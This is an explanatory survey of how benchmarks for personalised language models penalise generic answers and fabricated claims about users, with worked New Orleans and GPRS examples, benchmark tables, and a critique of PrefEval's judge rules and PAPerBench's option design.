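# Penalising generic answers in evaluations of personalised language models, and the conflict with hallucination checks

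## What these evaluations measure and how an answer can fail

A personalised language model answers with access to information about one user, from past conversations, a profile or stored notes. Chat assistants with a memory feature, such as ChatGPT, are familiar examples. To evaluate such a model, researchers give it a user history (everything about the user that the model receives or can retrieve during the test), ask it a question and grade the reply. Two faults matter most here. A generic answer is one that would be the same for any user. Researchers sometimes call it "safe", meaning noncommittal rather than harmless. A fabrication about the user is a claim about that person that the user history does not support. A model can easily avoid either fault by committing the other, so a test that checks for only one can reward a bad model.

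### How the model learns about the user

Developers can supply a user's history in two main ways. They can put all of it into the context window, the text a model reads before it answers, or keep it in a separate memory and fetch only the notes that look useful. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents 500 questions about long chat histories and divides the work of a memory into three stages. Indexing cuts past sessions into items and stores each under a search key. Retrieval finds the items that best match the new question. In the reading stage, the model writes its reply from those items.

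Both ways lose information. When Wu and colleagues gave 2024 models a full history of about 115,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), accuracy was 30 to 60% lower than when they gave them only the sessions that held the answer. Memory systems usually retrieve text by similarity of meaning, so they can miss a relevant fact in a conversation about something else. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with queries such as a request for a workout routine from a user whose age comes out only in chats on unrelated subjects. On the 895 hardest queries, a standard retriever placed a relevant session among its top five less than 1% of the time. Retrieval can also miss changes in preference. In *HorizonBench* (2026), every retrieval method did worse than giving the model the full history, because a message about a new job or a diagnosis may not mention the preference it alters. Better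 filtering can avoid the loss, and *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) reports matching the full history with 5% of its text. But a model that never receives the needed fact will probably give a generic answer.

### Six replies to one question

The benchmark PrefEval, introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), pairs users' stated preferences with later questions. In one pair, a user tells an assistant "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where jazz is one of the main attractions. Suppose the only other facts in the history are that the user is an accountant and has a cat. The model could reply in at least six ways.

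| Kind of reply | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Correctly personalised | Ride the streetcar through the Garden District, visit the National WWII Museum and take a swamp tour. I have left out the jazz clubs. |
| Generic | Wander the French Quarter, eat beignets and finish the evening with live jazz at Preservation Hall. |
| Abstaining | You haven't told me what you enjoy, so I can't say what would suit you. |
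| Asking a question | Would you like live music on this trip, or would you rather do without it? |
| Fabricating a preference | Since you love ghost stories, book a cemetery tour for your first evening. |
| Dragging in irrelevant facts | As an accountant you will like the streetcar fares, and your cat would love the swamp tour. |

Abstention means an explicit statement that the model does not know or was not told. Here the statement is false, because the user did mention jazz. The question has a similar fault, though answering it takes the user only one more message. The cemetery tour may be good advice, but "since you love ghost stories" is fabricated. The last reply is over-personalisation, which means using true information about the user where it is irrelevant or repetitive, or where it distorts the answer.

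Real replies mix these kinds. A question can contain a fabrication. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a trained questioner that began with "You mentioned" and went on to preferences the user had never stated. The user was also a language model, and it responded as if the preferences were real instead of correcting the mistake, which hid the fault during training.

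*LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark built on logs of user behaviour, includes a "swap test" for generic answers in its grading instructions. The grader imagines replacing the user's data with another person's and, if the advice still holds, treats it as essentially generic. The instructions also warn against giving high marks to a reply that repeats the user's details without reasoning from them, so just mentioning that the user is an accountant or has a cat should earn little credit.

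However, the swap test can wrongly penalise an answer that follows a user's dislike, because often the only sign of following it is that something has been left out. If the first reply in the jazz example did not include the sentence "I have left out the jazz clubs", its list would suit almost anyone. It would count as generic under the swap test, even though it fully respects the user's dislike. A grader who checks only that jazz is missing would pass this list, but would also pass a model that left jazz out by luck.

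### Why a hallucination check is not enough

The Preservation Hall reply would pass a test that counts only false or unsupported statements about the user, because it contains no statements about the user. A model that gave every visitor the same list would never fail such a test.

The standard way of measuring fabrication does not penalise generic answers. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked for things like a birthday present or a description of the person's home. They distinguish unsupported claims about a user from ordinary hallucination, which concerns facts about the world. Their main measure is the share of a model's claims about the user that rest on a stereotype or on nothing. It was between 35% and 49% for every model. A reply that makes no claims about the user does not affect this share. Sun and colleagues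 do not recommend avoiding such claims, because in their view "eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalization".

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that generic replies can score well in a test of ordinary chatbots. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context, and were told to mark down anything illogical or factually wrong. To exploit the gap in this test, the Google researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. The researchers therefore added a second question, whether the reply was specific to the conversation. GenericBot scored zero on specificity and DialoGPT 39%, so DialoGPT led on the average of the two measures, 51% to 35%.

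### Dull replies and the first penalty on them

By then dialogue researchers had been complaining about dull replies for years. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, examined a model trained on film subtitles and found that four stock phrases, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of everything it produced. They traced the habit partly to the training data, where such phrases are common, and partly to the rule for choosing a reply. The model picked the reply *T* with the highest probability given the message *S*, and a bland reply is fairly probable after almost any message. Their remedy was to subtract a penalty and pick the *T* that maximises

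log *p*(*T*|*S*) − λ log *p*(*T*).

Here *p*(*T*) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message, and λ sets how heavily that probability counts against the reply. This penalty lowers the scores of replies that would fit any message relative to those that fit this message in particular.

Replies did become more varied, but it is less clear whether they became more informative. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021), a later attempt at the same problem, reports that the objective often failed to make them so. In a more relevant example from Li and colleagues, the original model ranked "I don't know" first when asked "How old are you?" Under the new objective, the top candidates included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Five". Similar answers were already on the original list, further down. The penalty moved them up without making any of them truer, and "I don't know" was arguably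 the best reply for a program that has no age. These invented answers are about the speaker rather than the user, but a penalty on generic answers about a user can work in the same way.

### Why a penalty on generic answers is not enough

Without the remark about jazz, nothing in the history bears on what the user likes to do on holiday, so the generic list is a decent answer. If the test still fails it, and also fails abstentions and questions as unhelpful, the model can pass only by writing something that looks personal. The ghost-story reply would pass with a grader who looks only for answers that address the user and are specific.

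Zhao and colleagues found that prompts meant to make models follow a user's preferences also led them to invent preferences or refuse to answer. Whether a model has to choose between a generic answer and an invented detail depends on what else the criteria allow. The rubric in *The Severance Problem* (2026) lowers the score for both generic advice and unsupported claims about the user, but gives credit for naming or asking about missing facts that could change the decision.

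### Settled, silent and irrelevant items

Developers can make a model's answers too generic or too personalised with a single instruction. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests when models should leave stored memories unused, includes one instruction to put "accurate, generic responses" ahead of personalised ones and another containing the claim that "a personalized response is always better than a generic one". Neither instruction can be right for every question, because the user's history is more useful for some questions than for others.

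On a settled item, the user's history determines the answer. The jazz case is a settled item, so a generic reply that sends the user to Preservation Hall clearly fails.

On a silent item, the user's history lacks the needed information, and the right reply depends on the question. If the user wants ideas for New Orleans and has never mentioned any preferences, the model can give a generic list or ask a short question. If the user asks "Which hotel did I book there?" and never mentioned a booking, no generic answer exists and the model should abstain. Wu and colleagues include 30 such false-premise questions among their 500, and the correct response to each is "I don't know".

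An irrelevant item is a question whose answer shouldn't depend on the user's history. For example, a user's dislike of jazz has no bearing on which time zone New Orleans is in. A harder kind of irrelevant item touches on something in the history but gives no reason to bring it up, such as asking the same user's assistant "Where in New Orleans did jazz begin?" *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 418 irrelevant items, 100 of them of this harder kind. GPT-4o-mini without any memory, which could only answer generically, scored above 99 out of 100 on both kinds. With each of four memory systems attached, it scored between 37 and 78.

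Test writers label each item using the user's whole history, but the model may see only a few retrieved notes. If those notes leave out the user's remark about jazz, the grader expects an answer that reflects it, but the model has nothing to base one on. It is still fair to count a generic reply as a failure of the whole system, since the user did make the remark. But the fault then lies in retrieval, and training the model never to answer generically would teach it to guess.

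The other complication is that evidence of a user's preference varies in strength. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 500 dialogues in five languages and chose the reply they preferred. When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, annotators chose the reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. When the evidence was ambiguous or partial, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and most choices were split almost equally between asking for information, checking whether the preference still held, and offering options without committing to one. Annotators were not offered a plain generic answer, so the study did not measure how they would have rated one. Its results do show that a user who mentioned disliking one jazz concert years ago should probably get a question or a mixed list of suggestions.

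Knowing when to ask the user is a separate skill, which a longer history does not provide. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone for the user, separates requirements that the agent can find in the history from those it can learn only by asking. With more history, the agents asked fewer needless questions but got no better at asking the necessary ones, and one model's coverage of the necessary ones fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

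### Who does the grading

Most of these tests grade answers in one of two ways. Some use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answer against written criteria. Others are multiple-choice tests, in which the model picks one of several prepared replies and a program checks the choice against an answer key.

Judge models do well when they have a definite fact to look for. The one Wu and colleagues used agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. Deciding whether a reply properly uses what the user said is harder. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) asked judges to label replies as using the user's history correctly, too little or too much. Humans recognised 94.4% of the replies that used it too little, while the best judge model recognised 63.9%. The judge models often detected a fault but labelled it as the opposite one, which would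 lead a developer to reduce personalisation in a model that already personalised too little.

Multiple-choice tests need no judge, but they measure whether a model can recognise a good reply, which is easier than writing one. Dey and colleagues tested eight models both ways. When the evidence about a preference was uncertain, the models picked an acceptable reply out of four 82% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 50%. When they wrote their own replies, 37% were acceptable.

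## Generic answers as wrong options in multiple-choice tests of long-history recall

A multiple-choice test can penalise generic answers without a judge model by including one among the wrong options. Gu (2026), in *Long Context, Less Focus*, did this with a benchmark called PAPerBench, in which another wrong option contains an invented detail. When a model gets a question wrong, its choice shows which kind of mistake it made. Gu also varied the length of the user history to see how it affects accuracy and the mistakes models make.

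### How PAPerBench works

Gu began with about 2,000 short descriptions of fictional people from PersonaHub, a public collection. The language model Qwen3-235B added habits, preferences and requirements to each description and wrote a background text around it. The model then lengthened the text in repeated rounds, each time continuing from where it had stopped. The resulting histories come in eight lengths, from 1K to 256K tokens (1K is roughly 750 words). Each has one question about what the user wants. Twelve further questions, such as how many phone numbers the text contains, concern privacy.

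In Gu's main example, the user is a software developer who works on internet-connected devices with GPRS modules, small radio parts that send data over a mobile network. The history shows that the developer likes concise, structured comparisons. The user's query, "Recommend a few GPRS modules for IoT projects," is vague. The model must choose which of five options best reflects the user's intent and preferences.

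| Option | Content | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | Describes the developer and asks for three or four GPRS modules, compared in a short table on power use, reliability and ease of integration, with other kinds of module excluded | None |
| B | Same as A, but without the exclusion | Missing requirement |
| C | Asks for a comparison without mentioning the user or the field of work | Context ignored |
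| D | Same as A, plus a project name that appears nowhere in the history | Hallucinated detail |
| E | Same as A, but demands both brevity and exhaustive technical detail | Bad structure |

Gu calls the wrong options near-misses because each is meant to break exactly one of the constraints that option A satisfies. Option C is the generic answer.

All five options are rewritten requests rather than finished answers, and even option A doesn't recommend a module. The test measures whether a model can recognise what the user wants, which is only the first step towards a good answer. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks A, so choosing a generic option lowers the score as much as choosing one with an invented detail.

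### Accuracy at different lengths

The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the six models that Gu tested at all five of these lengths. Guessing would score 20%.

| Model | 1K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 79.36 | 77.48 | 76.82 | 68.21 | 58.07 |
| Claude-haiku-4.5 | 70.08 | 64.24 | 56.95 | 63.58 | 52.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.42 | 64.90 | 58.94 | 56.95 | 49.03 |
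| Mistral-123B | 51.61 | 49.67 | 34.44 | 36.42 | 37.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.38 | 40.40 | 37.09 | 38.41 | 38.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.03 | 29.14 | 26.49 | 28.48 | 8.39 |

Every model did worse at 128K than at 1K. PrefEval, the benchmark behind the jazz example, also found that models follow preferences less well as conversations get longer. But scores fell less steadily than Gu suggests. Claude-haiku-4.5 gained more than six points between 32K and 64K, and Qwen3-235B lost 11 points by 32K and nothing after that. Llama-3.3-70B scored far below chance at 128K, the limit of its context window, so it may have failed to return a usable answer letter on many questions.

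The length of the history explains only part of the errors. Qwen3-235B got 62% of questions wrong at 128K, but it already got 52% wrong at 1K, where the whole history would fit on two or three pages and finding the right passage can hardly be the main difficulty.

### Which wrong options the models chose

For Gemini-3-flash and Qwen3-235B, Gu breaks the errors down by type. Multiplying each type's share of the errors by the model's error rate gives its share of all answers, in per cent:

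| Option chosen | Gemini, 1K | Gemini, 128K | Qwen, 1K | Qwen, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.4 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| Missing requirement | 15.2 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| Bad structure | 3.3 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Hallucinated detail | 2.2 | 8.7 | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| Context ignored (generic) | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

At 128K, both models picked the hallucinated option far more often than the generic one. Each picked the generic option in about 1.3% of cases, while Gemini picked the hallucinated option in about 8.7% and Qwen in about 27.7%.

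These figures are based on few answers. They are consistent with a test of about 155 questions, on which each model chose the generic option twice at 128K, while Gemini chose the hallucinated one 13 times and Qwen 43 times. Gemini's 1K column is especially rough, because its error shares fit a total of 19 errors while its accuracy implies about 32. The generic option's share of Gemini's errors spiked to 24% at 16K before dropping to 7% at 32K, but that spike could come from about six answers.

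Gu concludes that longer histories shift errors from missing requirements towards bad structure and hallucination. Gemini's errors follow this pattern, but Qwen's follow it only for bad structure, since hallucinations fell from 51% of its errors at 1K to 45% at 128K.

The badly structured option accounts for nearly all of the ten points of accuracy that Qwen loses and most of the 21 that Gemini loses. A request for both brevity and exhaustive detail contradicts itself, and a reader can see that without knowing anything about the user. So much of what looks like forgetting the user may be a more general decline in how accurately models compare options after a very long text.

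Gu reports using Qwen3-235B to write wrong options and then tested the same model on them, which makes its results harder to interpret. The model may be unusually likely to choose answers it invented, which would inflate its hallucination figure. Familiarity with its own writing could also have helped it reject them. Testing it on options written by a different model would show which effect is larger.

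### Does diluted attention explain the decline?

Gu offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of length. Language models combine information from a text through a mechanism called attention. Each token *i* gets a score *s*ᵢ for how well it matches what the model needs at that moment, and its weight is exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all *n* tokens. The weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that *m* tokens contain what the model needs to know about the user. If exp(*s*) averages *a* for those tokens and *b* for the rest, the relevant tokens together get a weight of roughly

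*ma* / (*ma* + (*n* − *m*)*b*).

With *m* fixed, this share shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* once *n* is large. For example, if there are 50 relevant tokens and *a* is 100 times *b*, those tokens get 84% of the weight in a history of 1,000 tokens and less than 4% in a history of 128,000.

Under Gu's theorem, the weight of the relevant tokens tends to zero as the history grows, provided that their scores are independent draws from one distribution, the other tokens' scores are independent draws from a second, and *a* and *b* are finite, with *b* above zero. A corollary covers two histories that differ only in their relevant tokens. The model's answers to them become the same in the limit if each answer depends on the history only through this weighted average and changes smoothly with it, and if the values being averaged have bounded variance.

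These are strong assumptions. They keep the score distributions the same however long the history is, whereas a real model might learn to give relevant tokens higher scores in longer texts. In the example above, raising their scores by about 4.9 would restore the 84%. Real models also have many layers, each with many attention mechanisms, so the history can affect the answer through more than a single weighted average. Gu notes one exception to the dilution, which is that in most language models a token can attend only to earlier text, so irrelevant material that comes later cannot dilute that token's attention. But this doesn't help with a question at the end of a history, because all the irrelevant material comes before it.

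Gu expects from the corollary that answers will drift towards "population-level priors", meaning what suits people in general. If this meant generic answers, models should choose the generic option more often when histories are long, but they barely did. The fall in overall accuracy is compatible with diluted attention, but also with many other explanations.

However, PAPerBench is a weak test of the prediction, because its options supply the information that the model may have lost. In the GPRS example, four of the five options describe the developer. A model that retained nothing about the user could still notice that option C does not.

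### Could a model answer without reading the history?

The same feature creates a shortcut to the correct option. Each wrong option changes A in one place, so A has the most in common with the others. Only C leaves out the developer, only D names a project and only E contradicts itself. Of the remaining two, B lacks an exclusion that A, D and E share. A model could therefore find A by looking for the option with nothing unusual in it. The scores are modest, so models probably don't do this reliably, but the scores don't show how many correct choices were made this way.

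The simplest check is to give the model the questions without the history. If accuracy stays well above chance, the model can guess answers from the options. Gu's ablation experiments, which change one part of the set-up at a time, cover only the privacy questions.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of this check, although its questions are about websites that an AI agent has used rather than about a human user. Without records of the agent's past sessions, the best model tested answered 14.1% of the questions correctly. The paper also tests whether the records are enough to answer from. GPT-5.4-mini scored 4.5% with no records, 65.3% with the sessions that contained the answer, and 86.3% with short extracts around the evidence plus some notes. The second check matters because a low score without the records might mean only that the questions are unanswerable.

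Sometimes the check shows that the history hardly helps. In *APeB* (2026), a model picks the item that a particular user wants from a list of candidates. GPT-5.2 put the right item first 23.8% of the time with no history and 24.7% with six earlier records. But models did better with the user's own history than with a shuffled or altered one, so they made some use of it. The choice of wrong options also mattered, because when these were random items, models could often succeed by matching the topic of the query, without knowing the user.

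Reviewers can do both checks by hand if the test is small. In *AdaptArena* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, reviewers confirmed that each of the 480 tasks was ambiguous without the user's history and had a clear solution once the agent had worked out the user's preference.

### Filtering out questions that models can guess

Another approach, which *HorizonBench* applies very strictly, is to discard every question that a model can answer without the history. Its questions offer five possible replies to a simulated user, each suited to a different version of the same preference, and the histories cover six months of conversation, averaging about 163,000 tokens. Five models attempted each candidate question without the full history, and the researchers kept only the questions that all five got wrong. That left 4,245 out of 45,006, or 9.4%. If the five had guessed at random and independently,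 about a third would have remained (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), so the models must have been able to infer many answers from the options or the visible part of the conversation.

This filter is why models can score below chance on *HorizonBench*. Ten of the 25 models in the main test got less than 20%, and GPT-5 got 13.5%. The filter keeps only questions where the reply that looks best at first sight is wrong, so a model that fails to use the history and picks that reply will do worse than one that picks at random. None of the options is worded generically, but the filter has much the same effect as adding a generic wrong option, because it penalises a model for choosing what would seem right for anyone.

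The filter also has a drawback, because it removes the questions about the many real users who want what most people want. A model that did well on *HorizonBench* by always avoiding the obvious reply would serve those users badly.

The strictness of the filter also strongly affects the scores. When the researchers relaxed it to keep questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how far any model is above or below chance. Even that comparison may be slightly unfair, since four of the five models used for filtering were also among the 25 tested.

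Unlike Gu, *HorizonBench* could test whether models benefit from questions written by their own family, because three different models wrote its questions. It found no such advantage. Claude models scored 4.8 points lower on the questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on the rest, and OpenAI models scored 2.6 points lower on those from OpenAI's o3. This is weak evidence about Qwen3-235B on PAPerBench, where the set-up was quite different.

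### Answers based on outdated preferences

*HorizonBench* mainly studies answers that rely on an outdated preference, a mistake that is neither generic nor invented. In its opening example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never tells the assistant about the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a Socratic reply would rest on something she did say, so a test that only checks for support in the history would pass it.

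To measure this, the researchers included the old preference among the wrong options whenever a preference had changed. If a model's errors on these questions were spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25% would fall on the old preference. The 25 models averaged 29.2%, and every model was above 25%.

However, most of the excess comes from the questions that o3 wrote, where the outdated option accounted for 38.2% of errors. The share was only 25.7% on questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini-3-flash. Accuracy was also only slightly lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones (25.1% against 27.9%). So there is some evidence that models favour outdated preferences, but its strength depends heavily on which model wrote the questions.

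For 60 questions, the researchers showed three people the old preference and the conversation about an event, such as a promotion. A majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of cases. This is reassuring evidence that the "correct" preference follows from the event, but the answer key is debatable for the remaining questions.

### Giving the model only the relevant passages

Evaluators can test whether a question needs the history by removing it. They can also keep only the relevant passages, to test whether the difficulty lies in finding them. If accuracy then rises sharply, the model's problem was recall, but if it stays low, the model couldn't use the evidence it had.

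*HorizonBench* tested this on 200 questions about changed preferences, with two recent models. The input included only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the conversation about the life event, and any later ones that reflected the new preference. This cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300.

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
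| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model did better when it had less to read. Both improved when the user stated the new preference outright, while an irrelevant sentence in the same place made no clear difference. So the models had failed to infer the change, which a better search through the history would not have fixed.

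Even with the new preference spelled out, GPT-6 Astra got half of the questions wrong. This may be partly because the options are hard to tell apart. When the two models read single options and had to name the preference each reflected, they gave the intended answer about 82% of the time. The filter probably contributes too, since it selects questions on which another option looks more attractive.

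This contrasts with the factual questions in the original *LongMemEval*, where models did much worse with the full history than with the relevant sessions alone. A question like "Which hotel did I book?" mostly tests recall. Working out what a new chief executive would now like to hear also takes inference, so a generic or outdated answer to that kind of question doesn't show that the model failed to recall the relevant passage.

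### PersonaMem and its successor

PersonaMem is another multiple-choice test of long histories, and its wrong options are closer to what a careless assistant might write. In *Know Me, Respond to Me*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 people whose lives and tastes change across as many as 60 conversations. In each of about 6,000 questions, the model chooses among four replies to the user's latest message. The wrong replies are usually reasonable on their own but ignore the user's situation or rely on outdated facts. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without context.

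The best models of early 2025 scored about 52%, compared with 25% for guessing. They did fairly well at recalling facts and tracking changes (60 to 70%) and worse at applying the user's latest situation in a reply (30 to 50%). But some of the replies marked correct are debatable. In one example, a user who once praised the fixed schedule of a yoga class mentions having had no time to cook. The reply marked correct suggests a weekly bento delivery, on the assumption that the user loves routine. Some users would like that, but others would find the yoga class irrelevant. Three people reviewed 90 questions and judged the marked answer to be the best one in 90% of cases.

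*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and harder successor to PersonaMem. It has 1,000 simulated users who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, such as in an email they ask the assistant to improve. All four options are reasonable, but only one suits the particular user, so a sensible generic reply is wrong by design. Only about 30% of the generated questions passed the quality filters, one of which removed questions that a model could answer without the history. Leading models scored between 37% and 48%.

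As on *HorizonBench*, accuracy did not improve significantly when the researchers shortened the history, here from 128K to 32K tokens by removing unrelated conversations about programming and mathematics. This seems to conflict with Gu's theorem, which predicts a clear gain from removing irrelevant text. However, models may easily ignore a mathematics problem when the question is about dinner, and the irrelevant text in PAPerBench is much closer in subject to the relevant text.

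PersonaMem-v2 does support another part of Gu's argument, that models fall back on assumptions about the population. Averaged over models and lengths, accuracy was 48.9% when a user's preference matched a stereotype about people like them, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. But the resulting reply is often specific and wrong for the user, so a check for generic wording would miss it. Accuracy was lower still, at 17.5%, when a model had to tell the user's own preferences from someone else's, for example in a message that the user had only forwarded.

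### Choosing an answer and writing one

Dey and colleagues found that models recognise good replies more often than they write them, so multiple-choice tests probably make models look less generic than they are. A model writing its own reply might not mention the developer's need for low power consumption, but when four options mention it, the model only has to judge whether it belongs there.

Multiple-choice tests also give a model no way to abstain, or to show that it would have asked the user a sensible question in conversation. One prompt for PersonaMem, reproduced in *Evoking User Memory* (2026), tells the model to make its best guess if it doesn't know the answer, and treats anything other than a single letter as wrong.

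Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to real use by showing a model one PersonaMem reply at a time. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each reply, averaging the log-probability over its tokens so that longer replies weren't at a disadvantage, and counted the most probable reply as the model's choice. Llama-3.1-8B did better this way than when given all four replies together, which suggests that it could recognise a personalised reply without comparing it with the others, though it still didn't have to write one itself.

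PersonaMem-v2 tests models with both multiple-choice and written answers. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on written answers, which three copies of the same model graded. These similar scores don't mean the formats are equally difficult, since guessing earns 25% on multiple choice and almost nothing on written answers. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on multiple choice alone reduced its performance on written answers by 13.1% compared with training it on a mixture of the two formats. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model trained for that format will do in conversation.

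The latest version, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), drops multiple choice for its chatbot tasks. Its histories for 200 users are built from anonymised social media activity, and models must write replies, rank posts and carry out tasks. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching the history, scored 53.7% overall. The benchmark gives separate scores for personalised replies, for tasks that need a personal fact the user never shared, and for general questions where personal details would be out of place. When these scores are read separately, a model can't make up for inventing facts in the second category by personalising well in the first.

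| Task (higher is better) | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini-3.5-Flash, full history | Gemini-3.5-Flash, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised reply | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Fact the user never shared | 89.0 | 83.3 | 47.0 | 72.2 |
| General question | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |

The summary is a memory of a few thousand tokens that the model keeps up to date, and it replaces a history of around 400,000 tokens. With the summary, GPT-5.5 wrote better personalised replies but did worse on the two tasks that call for restraint. A test of personalisation alone would have shown only the improvement. Gemini-3.5-Flash improved on all three tasks, so a model can make better use of what a user has shared without inventing more.

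## Generic answers graded by a judge model

Researchers usually test whether a model can write a suitable answer, and not just recognise one, by asking a judge model to grade its replies. PrefEval, the source of the jazz example, is a useful case because Zhao and colleagues published the instructions they gave the judge. A judge following these instructions rejects most generic answers, but it accepts an answer based on an invented preference whenever the resulting advice suits the user.

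### How PrefEval builds its questions

Zhao and colleagues wanted questions whose usual answer would be wrong for the particular user. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write about 10,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later query. People and language models then removed pairs where the query contradicted the preference or already agreed with it, which left 1,000 pairs on 20 topics. In one, a user who will only drive electric cars asks for a car that offers luxury and performance. In another, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand.

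Each preference comes in three forms, for a total of 3,000 preference-query pairs. The user either states the preference in one sentence, reveals it by choosing among options the assistant offers, or mentions it in passing during a conversation about something else. Between the preference and the query, the researchers insert up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation from a public collection of real chats with language models. The history always contains the preference that the model needs to answer the query.

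### Four checks and four kinds of error

The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, answers four yes/no questions about each reply. Does it recommend something that violates the preference? Does it mention any preference of the user's? If so, does the preference it mentions differ from the true one? And does it give helpful suggestions? The answers determine the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Violates the preference? | Mentions a preference? | Mentions a wrong one? | Helpful? |
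|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the preference | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Hallucinated preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unhelpful | No | Yes or no | – | No |

A reply with none of these errors counts as correct. The rules don't cover replies that are unhelpful and also violate the preference, though presumably those fail too.

The next table shows the results of applying the rules by hand to the six New Orleans replies and three new ones. The user has said "I don't like jazz".

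| Reply | Violates? | Mentions a preference? | Wrong one? | Helpful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streetcar, museum and swamp tour, with "I have left out the jazz clubs" | No | Yes | No | Yes | Correct |
| French Quarter, beignets and live jazz | Yes | No | – | Yes | Unaware |
| "You haven't told me what you enjoy" | No | No | – | No | Unhelpful |
| "Would you like live music on this trip?" | No | No | – | No | Unhelpful |
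| "Since you love ghost stories", take a cemetery tour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| "As an accountant", you will like the streetcar fares | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| New: streetcar, museum and swamp tour, without comment | No | No | – | Yes | Correct |
| New: "Since you love brass bands", go to Preservation Hall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hallucinated preference |
| New: "You don't like jazz", so try a small jazz club | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Inconsistent |

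In the third check, the judge is given only the one preference that the item is about, and its instructions count any unrelated statement about the user as a hallucination. It can therefore mark the accountant reply as a hallucination even though the user really is an accountant.

The instructions are also unclear about the small jazz club. They define a violation as a recommendation that contradicts the preference without acknowledging it at all. On a strict reading, no reply could be inconsistent. But Zhao and colleagues found inconsistent replies, so the judge evidently applied the definition more loosely.

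### What the rules let through

The judge's instructions state that a reply can be acceptable without ever acknowledging the preference, as long as none of its recommendations conflict with it. A generic answer can therefore pass by chance, even if the model has not remembered the preference.

The results of Zhao and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a generic answer matches a user's preference by luck. With about 100,000 tokens between the preference and the query, and no prompt to use the preference, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku were correct on about 8% of items. Even if all of those were lucky, generic answers seldom pass. The rate was 0 to 2% for fashion but 21 to 23% for pet ownership. In one pet ownership item, a user with a phobia of birds wants a pet for an apartment, and a generic reply may well suggest a cat, which would pass.

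The more serious gap is that an invented preference counts as an error only if the reply also violates the user's true preference. The ghost-story reply therefore counts as correct even though the judge recorded a hallucination. Checking each claim about the user against the whole history would avoid this, and would also clear the accountant reply of fabrication.

By contrast, the rules require the judge to mark a reply as unhelpful if the model first says it can't follow the user's preference, even if good suggestions follow. This penalises the model for being honest when a memory system has failed to retrieve the user's remark.

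The rules give a model no reason to admit that it has lost track of the user's preference. It fails if it admits this, and it will probably fail if it gives the usual answer, because the researchers chose questions on which that answer is wrong. Inventing an unusual preference could even improve its chances. For example, a model that invents a user's love of ghost stories might recommend a cemetery instead of the usual jazz clubs.

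### Accuracy with and without a reminder

Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. They compared ordinary replies with replies to a query that ended in a reminder to consider the earlier discussion and give an answer "consistent with my preference". The table shows the percentage of correct replies when the user had stated the preference outright. A turn is one message and its reply. Ten turns are about 3,000 tokens, and 300 turns are about 100,000.

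| Model | Topics | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | All 20 | 13 | 99 | 8 | 55 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | All 20 | 16 | 92 | 7 | 32 |
| Mistral 8x7B | All 20 | 15 | 93 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | All 20 | 17 | 90 | – | – |
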